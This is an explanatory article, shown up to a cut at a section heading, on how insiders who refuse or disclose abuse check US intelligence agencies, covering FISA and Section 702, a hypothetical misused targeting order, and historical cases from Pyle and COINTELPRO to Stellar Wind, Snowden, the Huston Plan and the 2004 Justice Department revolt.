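# Automation and the insider check on intelligence agencies: whether machines remove the people who refuse or disclose abuse

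## What is the insider check on an intelligence agency?

The insider check on an intelligence agency is the limit on abuse that exists because insiders may refuse to take part in it or may disclose what they see. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the agency's systems, data or decisions, such as a career analyst, a contractor or a technician employed by a supplier. The check arose because secret work has needed many people, and no statute created it as an institution. It exists alongside the courts, committees and inspectors that supervise the agencies.

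### What an agency does and who watches it

Intelligence agencies gather information that others would rather keep private and turn it into something officials can act on. The work has three stages. In collection, the agency obtains raw material. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ specialise in signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is better known for recruiting human sources. In analysis, staff search this material, translate it, judge how far to trust it and write reports. In use, someone acts on a report, as when a president changes a negotiating position, a commander picks a target or the police make an arrest.

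Abuse can occur at any of these stages. An agency can intercept the messages of people the law protects, an analyst can search the stored messages for a former partner's name, and an official can use an accurate report to discredit a rival.

Few outsiders can notice abuse at an intelligence agency. Agencies classify most of what they do, so a person needs a security clearance to read about it. They also divide the most sensitive work into compartments, and even cleared staff can enter only those that their own task requires. This is meant to limit what one spy or careless employee can give away, but it also means that staff may know nothing about an abuse committed two desks away.

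The victim rarely knows either. A good deal of official wrongdoing comes to light because the person it harmed complains, but someone who doesn't know that an agency has copied their email has no reason to complain. One exception is that American prosecutors must give notice if they intend to use certain surveillance evidence in court. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US agencies, and its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists six criminal proceedings with such a notice in 2025.

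Formal overseers exist to make up for this. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether to approve much of the surveillance the government proposes. The intelligence committees of the House and Senate receive classified reports and write the laws under which the agencies operate. Inspectors general audit and investigate an agency from within, with some independence from its head. There are also independent bodies outside the agencies. The main American one is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), whose members can read classified material about surveillance programmes.

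These overseers see more than the public does, but their view is limited. The surveillance court hears applications for individual orders with no one arguing against them, and its orders are secret at first. An outside adviser must now take part in the court's yearly review of the largest programme, according to an April 2026 PCLOB staff report. Members of Congress may attend the court's proceedings only within limits. *Intelligence Oversight in Times of Transnational Impunity* (Bigo, Mc Cluskey and Tréguer, 2024) records a common view among scholars that courts are the weakest of the three branches at holding governments to account on national security, because they react to what others bring them. Reporting has a similar limit. Under the rules for the largest programme, as ODNI describes them, agencies report every identified breach to the court and to Congress, but someone, usually an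 insider, must first identify the breach.

### The surveillance law behind many of the cases

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 requires the US government to get a court's approval for much of its domestic surveillance for foreign intelligence, normally by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let the agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad under a single yearly approval instead of a separate order for each target. The section expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because existing court approvals last until their expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains.

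ODNI estimates that individual probable-cause orders covered 606 targets in 2025, while Section 702 covered 349,823. Americans may not be targeted under Section 702, but their calls, texts and emails with people who are targets are stored along with the rest, as KIOS's public radio report *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes. Congress has long argued over whether officials should need a warrant to search that store for an American's communications. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) notes that the law also underlies many of the disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

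The current approval runs out on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge. Congress had not restored the section by early December 2026. In November, Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reported that one Republican senator planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) found key lawmakers worried that the defence bill itself might fail for the first time in decades.

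### One invented order and four steps

An insider can stop or expose an abuse only if they can see the act, recognise it as wrong, are able to refuse or report it, and find someone who listens and has the power to do something about it.

Suppose the head of an NSA office wants to read the email of an aide to a US senator. Because the aide is an American in the United States, the head would have to show a judge probable cause, and could not. But the aide exchanges emails most days with a trade consultant in Brussels, a foreigner who does know something about a European government's tariff plans. The head therefore tells an analyst to start collecting on the consultant's address under the yearly approval. Congress barred the agencies from targeting a foreigner abroad in order to reach a known person inside the United States. This order breaks that rule, but nothing on the form would show it.

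Most of the people who handle the order see only part of it. The rules require a written, factual reason for every address or telephone number on which the agency collects, so the analyst writes one about a consultant in Brussels and tariffs. Three trained NSA analysts check the proposal, and a Justice Department team later reviews the record, as it does for each NSA targeting decision. All of them read the same true sentences about tariffs. The analyst who reads the incoming mail sees more, because she notices that the head's office wants everything the aide writes and has never asked about tariffs. If she searches the store for the aide's name, the system must keep a record of the search term, so an auditor or a system administrator (a technician who runs the computers, often with wider access than the analysts) could also come across it. They could easily overlook it, since the NSA, the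 CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 search terms about Americans in 2025, by ODNI's count.

Even a reader who notices may find it hard to recognise the wrong, because a lawful explanation may exist in a compartment she cannot enter. The FBI may have a court order on the aide, or the agency's lawyers may have reviewed and approved the whole thing. People can even miss their own breaches. *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes an example from an inspector general's review of NSA searches in early 2019. An analyst ran daily searches over several weeks before discovering that the general counsel had not approved them, and then reported the breach. In a second case, an auditor caught an analyst searching outside the approved dates. The system handled both, but they look like procedural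 slips, which could be found by checking the searches against an approval or a date range. Checking for an approval would not expose a problem with the Brussels order, because it has one.

If the employee reading the mailbox concludes that the order is wrong, she can act on that only if a route for doing so exists, she knows about it, and she can bear the consequences, which may include losing her clearance and her career. Refusing also stops the order only if it can't be carried out without her. If the head can give the mailbox to someone else, her refusal delays the work by only an afternoon. Companies face a similar problem. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, says that Yahoo refused to comply with a government directive in 2008, during a gap between Section 702's predecessor and Section 702 itself, and that the surveillance court held that the directive was still valid. A provider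 that keeps refusing after the court orders it to comply risks being held in contempt, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Finally, someone has to hear the employee's complaint. If she takes it to the inspector general, that office needs access to the compartment and enough independence to press a finding the agency will dislike. Even then, the office can only make recommendations; the 2019 review produced 13 for the NSA. A congressional committee can question the agency's director, but its members can seldom tell the public what they learned.

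An oversight board that insiders could take concerns to can also lose most of its members. By April 2026 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had only one, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). President Trump had fired two other members without cause, according to James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026), written while their case was before an appeals court. Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reported on 17 November that their lawyer had told the judges Congress meant the board to be independent of the president.

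Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of going right once the earlier ones have, the chance that this one reader completes all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The figures, like the order, are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real agencies, where the check can fail most of the time even if each step is fairly likely to go right.

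### Refusing, reporting and leaking

The reader of the consultant's mail has several courses open to her, and public argument tends to run them together.

An insider can refuse an order by declining it, delaying it, or threatening to resign over it, and she need not tell anyone who isn't already involved. If the refusal works, the only trace may be a quietly dropped order.

An employee who suspects wrongdoing can report it internally through a reporting channel, a route that the law provides for this purpose, such as an inspector general or an intelligence committee. The information then stays among people with clearances, who decide whether to act on it.

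She can also go to the public, usually through a journalist. An insider who reports suspected wrongdoing is a whistleblower whether she uses the official channel or a newspaper. Compartments make honest mistakes likely, and she would still be a whistleblower if it turned out that a judge had approved the surveillance of the aide and she was wrong about the law.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of secret information, whatever the motive. Leaking and whistleblowing can overlap. If the reader hands classified emails to a reporter, she is both a whistleblower and a leaker, though her admirers will use the first word and her prosecutors the second. If she takes the same emails to the inspector general, she has not leaked them, because the law allows that disclosure.

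Many leaks have nothing to do with exposing wrongdoing. A spy may pass documents to a foreign service for money or out of conviction, a young employee may post them online to impress friends, and a senior official may give a flattering secret to a friendly columnist. None of them intends to check abuse, though the documents posted to impress friends might happen to reveal some to the public. Like whistleblowers, these people can leak only because they have access to secrets. An agency that restricts access to stop spies therefore also restricts what potential whistleblowers can see, which makes them less able to disclose abuse.

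### Exposure and deterrence

The check works by exposure when an insider's report reaches someone who acts on it. It can also work earlier, by deterrence, without anyone having to refuse or report anything. In the earlier example, the head of the office needs an analyst to write a misleading reason, a reader to keep quiet and perhaps an administrator to ignore the search records. If, the day before giving the order, the head thinks one of them might talk, the prudent course is never to ask. No file is then created, and the senator's aide keeps writing to Brussels without knowing there was a plan.

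This makes deterrence hard to study. A list of famous disclosures omits every abuse that an official was too nervous to attempt, so it understates what insiders prevent by an unknown amount. Deterrence may well be the larger part of the check's value, but confident claims about it warrant caution, because an abuse that was deterred looks the same as one that nobody wanted to commit.

Deterrence also depends on what leaders expect, so it can weaken even if the staff are as principled as ever. An agency head has less to fear if they can hand-pick loyal subordinates, move the work into a tiny compartment, or obtain a legal memorandum that declares it lawful. Fear of exposure may even lead a determined official to take those precautions instead of behaving well. The argument that automation removes the check begins with this same list of necessary people, because each task that software takes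 over means one fewer person whom the head has to trust.

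## Who brought American intelligence abuses to light?

The best-known American disclosures between 1970 and 2013 came from an Army instructor, eight burglars, a young NSA analyst, a newspaper reporter, Senate staff, several senior NSA employees, a Justice Department lawyer and two technicians. Hardly any of them resembled the woman who reads the consultant's mail in the Brussels example. Most exposed a whole programme rather than one bad order, and some had only glimpsed what they exposed.

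### An Army instructor and his former colleagues

Christopher Pyle was a captain in Army intelligence, teaching at its school at Fort Holabird, Maryland, when he learned that the Army was spying on American civilians, as he recalls in American RadioWorks' *Chris Pyle*. The spying had started in 1965 to prepare for riots. According to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*, the Army ended up storing reports on clergymen, politicians, anti-war activists and civil rights workers in a database near Washington, and it shared information with the FBI, the CIA and local police.

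Pyle waited until he had left the service to go public. He approached the New York Times, which never answered, and the Washington Monthly then printed his article in January 1970. More than forty other outlets carried it, as Bigo and colleagues recount. The Army had not classified most of the programme, so Pyle could describe it without breaking any law. Readers were startled that the target was domestic. Americans had felt reasonably sure that Army intelligence was for use abroad, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970), published that October.

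Senator Sam Ervin, a conservative Democrat from North Carolina, contacted Pyle immediately and opened an inquiry. Working for Ervin, Pyle recruited more than 120 Army agents as sources. Some went on the record. The Congressional Record includes statements from several former soldiers, among them a Mr Sohier, who had served on the task force the Army created to handle Congress's questions about the programme. These witnesses made the inquiry much harder to dismiss than if it had relied on Pyle's word alone.

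In a second article that summer, Pyle reported that the Army was covering up the programme so that it could quietly revive it, and Congress had no way to check whether officers had obeyed the orders to destroy the files. The history *Senator Sam Ervin* describes more than a year of struggle against misleading statements from the Nixon administration. Ervin's staff on the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights published their findings as *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972). The Army disbanded the programme but, according to Bigo and colleagues, also tried to send the computer files to the NSA.

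### The burglars of Media, Pennsylvania

Many people in the anti-war movement believed that the FBI had planted informers among them, but they had no proof. To get it, eight of them broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, on 8 March 1971 and took about 1,000 documents, according to WHYY's *After exposing FBI's agenda against left in '71, burglars leave the shadows*. The group included a physicist, a religion professor and a college dropout who drove a cab and picked the locks. Fleischer (2014) reports in *How an unlikely group changed the face of the FBI* that they passed the files to journalists and that the FBI never caught them.

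At first nobody knew what the most important word in the stolen papers, COINTELPRO, meant. A year later Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC News, saw one of the documents in a Senate office and noticed the phrase "COINTELPRO—New Left" on its routing slip, according to Eddington's article on the burglary. Stern requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the FBI released some of them after 18 months in court. COINTELPRO was a secret FBI campaign against left-wing groups, begun in 1956, that used wiretaps, burglaries and forged documents.

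The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had ended the campaign on 28 April 1971, seven weeks after the break-in, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *FBI Director Hoover Terminates Illegal COINTELPRO Program*. That was almost a year before Stern noticed the name COINTELPRO. Hoover was not yet facing a scandal over the program, so his decision is about as close as the record comes to showing that fear of exposure changed the FBI's behavior.

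The Media case also counts against the insider check. COINTELPRO ran for fifteen years and needed agents, typists and supervisors across the country, but as far as anyone knows, none of them exposed it. It came to light only because outsiders broke into an FBI office.

### Perry Fellwock and the agency nobody wrote about

Perry Fellwock joined the Air Force in 1966, and the NSA picked him as an analyst. He tracked Soviet aircraft from a listening post in Turkey, then flew over Vietnam in planes that located enemy radio transmitters. He used such data to help prepare a map that guided a huge bombing raid, and afterwards he went to look at the bodies. In *After 30 Years of Silence, the Original NSA Whistleblower Looks Back*, Chen traces Fellwock's disclosure to his guilt over the raid and to the killing of student protesters at Kent State University in 1970. Fellwock wanted to stop the war,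 so he mailed an article under a false name to Ramparts, a radical magazine. Its editors invited him to Berkeley, taped hours of conversation with him and printed it as an interview in August 1972.

The interview gave the public its first broad account from inside the NSA, and the New York Times put it on the front page. Some of it was wrong. In *A Lack of Intelligence*, Morris (1972) mocked the idea that a young airman could have been a senior analyst and denied that the agency could read the important messages of major powers. But according to a National Observer report that the CIA filed alongside Morris's column, the Pentagon confirmed Fellwock's service as an NSA analyst, and intelligence officials privately conceded that his description of the agency's work was accurate. James Bamford, who has written three books about the NSA, told Chen that the claim about Soviet codes was exaggerated.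 Fellwock complained that the magazine had printed gossip he had meant only for the editors.

The interview led to little official action, and the editors did not get the congressional investigation of the NSA they had hoped for. Fellwock had mainly described how much the agency could intercept. The introduction to the interview claimed that the NSA recorded every transatlantic telephone call, which would have included many Americans' calls, but he brought no documents that a committee could use to question the agency's director. When Senate investigators turned to the NSA in 1975, they believed the press had never exposed anything about it.

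### The CIA writes down its own secrets

In May 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, discovered that the agency had helped two former officers carry out dirty tricks for President Nixon. Both had taken part in the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices at the Watergate building. Schlesinger ordered staff to report any past or present CIA activity that might fall outside its legal authority. Their 693 pages of answers became known as the "Family Jewels". *The CIA's Family Jewels* (Blanton, 2007) lists the 18 matters that Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, later put to the Justice Department. The CIA had opened mail to and from the Soviet Union for twenty years, tapped the telephones of two newspaper columnists, and collected files on more than 9,900 Americans connected with the anti-war movement.

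The papers show that some employees resented working on MHCHAOS, the operation that looked for foreign backing behind American dissent. Their resentment had an effect even without a public complaint. In late 1972 the CIA's inspector general worried that disaffected staff would leak MHCHAOS, and in 1973 the agency closed the operation's domestic part. Bigo and colleagues report that Senate investigators later concluded the risk of embarrassment had influenced that decision more than any belief that the work was illegal.

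The Family Jewels stayed secret for another year and a half. Lucien Nedzi, a congressman responsible for overseeing the CIA, knew about the file but did not tell his fellow committee members. On 22 December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had run a huge illegal operation against anti-war groups, and that an internal check of its files had turned up dozens of other illegal activities. Although Hersh worked outside the agency, his story depended on a record that CIA employees had written on their director's orders.

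President Ford appointed a commission under Vice-President Nelson Rockefeller, partly to head off Congress, but both chambers investigated anyway. The Senate's inquiry, led by Frank Church, became the better known. Pyle worked for it as an investigator, according to Democracy Now!'s *Christopher Pyle, Whistleblower Who Sparked Church Hearings of 1970s*. The White House resisted by withholding sensitive intelligence. *White House Efforts to Blunt 1975 Church Committee Investigation into CIA Abuses* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2015) attributes this effort largely to Dick Cheney, then a Ford aide. The Church Committee found in its final report that many illegal or abusive domestic operations had ended only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

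### How Senate staff reached the NSA's telegrams

The Church Committee assigned L. Britt Snider and a colleague to find out what the NSA had done wrong. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider describes months of failure. The public record on the agency consisted of one paragraph in a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The two Senate staff members cleared to know about its budget had never heard of anything troubling. Snider then found a handful of NSA retirees who were happy to talk, but the worst problems they described involved parking spaces and colleagues who cheated on their hours. None knew of any surveillance of Americans. The agency had divided its work so finely that he would learn of no abuses unless he happened to find the right person.

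The breakthrough came in May 1975, when the committee received the CIA's Family Jewels, which contained two references to the NSA. One said that the CIA had provided an office in New York where the NSA could copy telegrams, and the other that the CIA had asked the NSA to monitor certain Americans in the anti-war movement. Even then the NSA stalled until the New York Times reported in August that the agency had eavesdropped on Americans' international messages. Snider thinks this leak came from the committee's own staff. Within weeks of the report, the NSA arranged a briefing, and its retired deputy director, Louis Tordella, spent a Sunday afternoon telling Snider the rest.

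SHAMROCK, the telegram programme, grew out of wartime censorship in 1945. Three companies (RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International) gave the government copies of international telegrams, and by the 1960s a courier was carrying magnetic tapes by train from New York to the NSA's headquarters. MINARET, the second programme, was a watch list of American names that the NSA used to select messages from its collection, which included the SHAMROCK telegrams. In the early 1960s the list covered travel to Cuba and threats to the president. The agency expanded it in 1967 to people involved in anti-war and civil rights disturbances, and by 1973 it held 600 Americans' names.

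Nobody disclosed SHAMROCK for thirty years, although Tordella said that many NSA employees knew of it. He said that only one manager at a time ran the programme, and that he himself could go years without hearing about it. Each company limited the knowledge to two or three people. Some of those people saw a legal problem. Army memoranda that turned up in 1976 show that ITT at first refused to take part. The companies asked for promises that the government would not prosecute them, and two secretaries of defense gave such assurances in the late 1940s. The telegraph executives knew about the programme and could have stopped it, but they accepted protection from prosecution instead.

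Lawyers and officials inside government did more. The CIA gave up the New York office in 1973 because its lawyers were worried, and the watch list ended that autumn after Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned whether it was legal. SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975, when the Senate was already investigating, although an NSA briefer denied that the program's end was connected to the investigation. The committee voted to publish the story and name the companies over President Ford's objection, and Church read the report into the record on 6 November 1975. Congress passed FISA three years later.

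Twenty-three years after the inquiry, Snider, by then the CIA's inspector general, concluded that the experience had made the NSA especially scrupulous about Americans' communications. His view had some basis in experience, but about two years later the agency was collecting those communications without the court's approval.

### Stellar Wind

Stellar Wind was the code name for surveillance that President George W. Bush authorised in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, without orders from the surveillance court. The NSA collected the content of international calls and emails when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda or related groups. It also collected telephone and internet metadata (records of who had contacted whom and when) in bulk, including those of huge numbers of Americans under no suspicion. The White House told a few members of Congress and the chief judge of the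 surveillance court about the program, and forbade them to discuss it.

William Binney, one of the NSA's senior technical directors, retired that same month after more than thirty years at the agency. He believed colleagues were spying on Americans with methods he had helped design. In 2002 he complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, along with his former colleagues Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis and Diane Roark, who followed the NSA for the House intelligence committee. Thomas Drake, a senior executive still working at the NSA, gave the inspector general information and told his superiors and the agency's lawyers that the surveillance was illegal.

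These people knew the system and used the channels the law provided. But their joint complaint was mostly about the waste in choosing Trailblazer, an expensive analysis system, over ThinThread, a cheaper one that Binney's group had built with protections for Americans' identities. The inspector general investigated that complaint and kept most of the findings classified. Roark raised the agency's surveillance itself with the committee's leadership and the NSA's director, but the surveillance continued. Drake eventually gave a Baltimore Sun reporter information about the agency's mismanagement, and the government later prosecuted him.

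The public learned of the surveillance in another way. Thomas Tamm was a lawyer in the Justice Department office that prepared applications to the surveillance court. He noticed that certain applications went only to the chief judge, and his colleagues would not explain why when he asked. In 2004, within a few months of a threat by senior Justice Department officials to resign over part of the programme, he called the New York Times from a public phone. Tamm did not know how the programme worked, but he could say that something was bypassing the normal procedure.

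James Risen and Eric Lichtblau published the story on 16 December 2005. Their editors had held it for about a year after the administration argued that it would damage security. The reporters relied on nearly a dozen current and former officials. Tamm was one source among several, as is probably usual for a leaker in a story of this size, though later accounts tend to credit whoever has come forward by name.

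Mark Klein was a technician at AT&T in San Francisco, and he worked on equipment into which the company had fitted splitters. A splitter divides the light in a fibre-optic cable so that an identical copy of the traffic runs down a second line. The copy went to a locked room, 641A, which only people with NSA clearance could enter. Klein had no clearance and had signed no secrecy agreement with the government, but he had wiring diagrams and understood that a splitter copies everything on a line, whoever sent it. He retired in 2004, and after the Times report he took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that was preparing to sue AT&T.

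His evidence could show that the company copied the traffic, but not what happened behind the door, and he never claimed otherwise. The lawsuit failed because the 2008 act that created Section 702 also gave companies that had helped the government immunity from such claims. By then, the administration had moved the surveillance under the court's supervision in stages.

One result was a law that permitted much of what the insiders had exposed. Félix Tréguer, in the volume by Bigo and colleagues, argues that after a scandal breaks, officials negotiate and new law legalises the disputed powers while adding oversight that shields the agencies from harsher criticism. He once called this the "Snowden paradox" and now thinks it describes surveillance scandals generally. The sequence fits 2005 to 2008 well, but it is less convincing as evidence that exposure achieved nothing. Yearly court approval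 and written targeting rules give an inspector standards to check an agency against, and Stellar Wind had offered outsiders neither.

### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden had worked for the CIA and then as a system administrator for Dell, an NSA contractor. In the spring of 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, at an NSA site in Hawaii. Administrators have to move and back up files they have no need to read, so he could reach documents from programmes he had never worked on. The compartments that had limited Snider's retirees restricted him much less because he maintained the systems. He copied a very large number of files, flew to Hong Kong in May and gave material to the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras. Barton Gellman, who wrote for the Washington Post, also received documents.

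The Guardian published the first article on 5 June 2013. It reproduced a surveillance court order that required a Verizon company to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. This was the telephone part of Stellar Wind, and since 2006 it had rested on Section 215, the Patriot Act's business records provision. Later articles covered collection under Section 702 and a great deal of spying on foreign countries.

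Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten officials before he leaked the documents. The NSA said in 2014 that it had found one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute, and no evidence that he had complained about any programme. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as raising a concern, since a remark to a colleague, unlike a formal complaint, leaves no record. No document released so far shows that he complained about the telephone programme to an inspector general or a congressional committee. He argued that official channels would not have protected a contractor, and that the officials who ran them had already approved the surveillance.

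He had a point about approval. Judges of the surveillance court had repeatedly renewed the telephone programme, so an employee who asked whether it was lawful would have been told, truthfully, that a court had approved it. Other courts disagreed once they could hear the other side. Earlier lawsuits had failed because nobody could prove that the government had collected their records, but the American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer and could now cite the published order. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The following month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection, left the records with the telephone companies and provided for outside advisers who can argue before the surveillance court. In 2020 a second appeals court, in California, held that the programme had broken the law.

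The case that Snowden did harm rests mainly on the rest of the files. In a 2016 report, the House intelligence committee said that he took about 1.5 million files and that most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, but concerned military and intelligence work of interest to foreign adversaries. Intelligence officials also said that terrorist groups changed how they communicated after the articles appeared. These claims are difficult to test because the detailed damage assessments remain secret and the officials had reasons to present the harm as large. Gellman called parts of the committee's report false. Still, exposing so many working methods probably did some harm, and several articles described spying on foreign governments that was legal under American law.

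The PCLOB, however, reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the telephone programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation, so ending it seems to have done little harm. Eric Holder, the attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate, but had also acted illegally and harmed American interests. Both judgements can be right, because they concern different documents. Snowden could have published the order to Verizon, which was enough to start the lawsuits that followed, without taking the military files.

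### Sorting the cases

Fellwock is the only person in the table below whose job at the time was to analyse intercepts, and he exposed the NSA's reach more than any particular misuse of it. The two technicians brought physical or documentary proof. Tamm knew of an anomaly in the paperwork, but reporters needed other officials to explain it. Some of the table's labels are debatable, because Pyle was an officer who taught and Binney had long experience of analysis before he held a senior post.

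The table leaves out every abuse that nobody exposed, so it can't show how often insiders succeed. SHAMROCK, which ran for three decades, suggests how large that gap might be. Investigators looking for wrongdoing at the NSA found it because somebody at the CIA remembered that the CIA had once lent the agency an office. Without that loan, the programme might well be missing from the table. The table also favours famous cases over quiet ones, in which a report to a supervisor ended an abuse and no journalist heard of it. Counting the rows therefore shows who the known disclosers were, but gives little evidence about which kind of employee is most likely to speak up.

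| Who exposed it | Case | What came out | Route | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Perry Fellwock, 1972 | The NSA's worldwide reach | Radical magazine | Front-page news, but no congressional inquiry into the NSA until 1975 |
| Technician | Mark Klein, 2006 | AT&T's copying of internet traffic for the NSA | Civil liberties group and press | Lawsuit, then immunity for the companies |
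| Technician | Edward Snowden, 2013 | Bulk telephone records, Section 702 collection and foreign spying | Journalists | Court rulings and the USA Freedom Act |
| Lawyer | Thomas Tamm, 2004–05 | Signs of surveillance outside the normal court process | Newspaper, alongside other sources | The Times report, then new surveillance law |
| Official | Christopher Pyle, 1970 | Army surveillance of civilians | Magazine, then Senate inquiry | The Army disbanded the programme |
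| Official | CIA staff, 1973 | The "Family Jewels" | Internal reports on the director's order | A file that later guided investigators |
| Official | William Binney, Thomas Drake and colleagues, from 2001 | Waste at the NSA and warrantless surveillance | Superiors, inspector general and congressional committee; later, for Drake, a newspaper | A classified report on waste, while the surveillance continued |
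| Outsider | Burglars in Media, Pennsylvania, 1971 | FBI spying on activists and the name COINTELPRO | Theft, then journalists | Hoover ended COINTELPRO |
| Investigator | Seymour Hersh, 1974 | The CIA's domestic operations | Newspaper | The Rockefeller, Church and House inquiries |
| Investigator | Church Committee staff, 1975 | SHAMROCK and MINARET | Senate inquiry | Publication over the president's objection, then FISA |

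## When have intelligence officials refused orders?

The best-documented refusals in American intelligence came from senior officials. An FBI director refused in 1970, and a group of Justice Department lawyers and another FBI director did so in 2004. Abroad, reservists of an Israeli signals unit refused publicly in 2014, and a deputy head of South Korea's intelligence service says he declined to carry out his president's order in 2024. Successful refusals may leave little evidence, so the known cases lean towards senior people whose disputes were later investigated.

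### Hoover and the Huston Plan

President Nixon summoned J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, and other intelligence chiefs to a meeting on 5 June 1970. He wanted them to find out more about Americans who opposed his government. The agencies drew up a list of options. The Church Committee heard in 1975 that Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, had recommended the extreme ones and that Nixon had approved them. The Huston Plan would have let the agencies open Americans' mail, burgle their homes and offices, intercept their international messages and recruit more informers on campuses.

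Most of the agencies' report argued that existing restrictions were excessive, but, as the National Security Archive (2020) points out, its footnotes recorded the FBI's objections to each method of collection. When Huston sent out the approved plan in July, Hoover went to the attorney general, John Mitchell, who had never heard of it. Mitchell took the objections to Nixon, and within days the White House withdrew the plan.

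Hoover was running COINTELPRO at the time, so his reasons had little to do with the rights of protesters. According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports*, he had cut back burglary and electronic surveillance in the mid-1960s and had broken off formal liaison with the CIA in March 1970. The plan would also have put a committee of rival agencies over his bureau. William Sullivan, the FBI official who had helped write the options, testified that Hoover would have accepted burglary and mail opening if someone above him took the responsibility. Sullivan had fallen out with Hoover by the time he testified, but Hoover's memorandum to Mitchell supports his account. In it, Hoover offered to carry out the plan at Mitchell's direction if the FBI could ask for his specific authorisation each time. Huston had sent the plan out under his own name, with nothing signed by Nixon.

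Much of what the formal order would have authorised happened even though the order was dropped, and some of it was already going on without Nixon's knowledge. The Church Committee found that the CIA and FBI ran twelve illegal mail-opening programmes between 1940 and 1973. One intercepted more than 215,000 items, and the CIA's largest lasted until 1973. Hoover had kept the FBI out of the plan, and in 1971 the White House, where aides thought the bureau too reluctant, set up its own small team, the "Plumbers". They burgled the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War.

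### The 2004 revolt at the Justice Department

Stellar Wind, the warrantless surveillance that Bush began after September 11, rested on a secret legal opinion that John Yoo wrote in November 2001. Yoo was a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the rest of the government what the law allows. He argued that the president's wartime powers overrode FISA. Today in Civil Liberties History notes that he didn't mention the Supreme Court's 1952 Youngstown decision, which set the basic framework for presidential power. Few lawyers could have noticed the omission, because the White House itself decided who could read the opinion and kept it even from the NSA's own lawyers.

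Jack Goldsmith took charge of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, read John Yoo's legal analysis of the surveillance program and concluded that he could not defend it. James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, agreed. They were most troubled that the analysis meant ignoring an act of Congress without fully telling Congress, according to the inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*. On 7 March 2004, White House officials told Goldsmith and his colleague Patrick Philbin that they saw no need to change anything, according to an extract on the EFF's timeline of the surveillance.

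Bush had to renew the programme by 11 March. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and Comey, acting in his place, would not sign. On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel and chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask him instead, but he also refused. The next day Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the counsel's signature in place of the attorney general's.

The first refusal changed only the name on the form, but the prospect of resignations moved Bush. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps* reported that Comey and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, threatened to resign because they believed the programme was illegal. Bush had also tried to authorise parts of the collection retroactively, but this did not satisfy them, according to the History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room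 Showdown*. Comey later testified that he expected Ashcroft and their senior aides to resign as well. On 12 March Bush told Mueller that he would make the changes the department wanted, according to an account of that testimony by the Center for American Progress Action Fund, a partisan group.

Comey and Goldsmith won real but limited changes to the programme. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk that month, but resumed four months later, in July, under an order from the surveillance court. It kept intercepting calls and emails without warrants. Another EFF extract shows that Goldsmith and Philbin supplied a new opinion on 6 May, which gave those interceptions a legal basis they could accept, Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force. The Inspectors General found that the dispute had concerned activities other than the interceptions Bush later acknowledged.

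No law required the attorney general to certify the programme, but officials told the inspectors general that his approval gave it "a sense of legitimacy", according to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Working thread on warrantless wiretapping IG report* (2009). The NSA was doing something new, and its staff wanted to know that the attorney general had approved it. Ashcroft had been giving that approval for more than two years before anyone in his department told him that the reasoning was bad. The public did not know about the revolt while it was happening, and Comey first described the hospital visit publicly in May 2007.

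### FBI agents at a CIA prison

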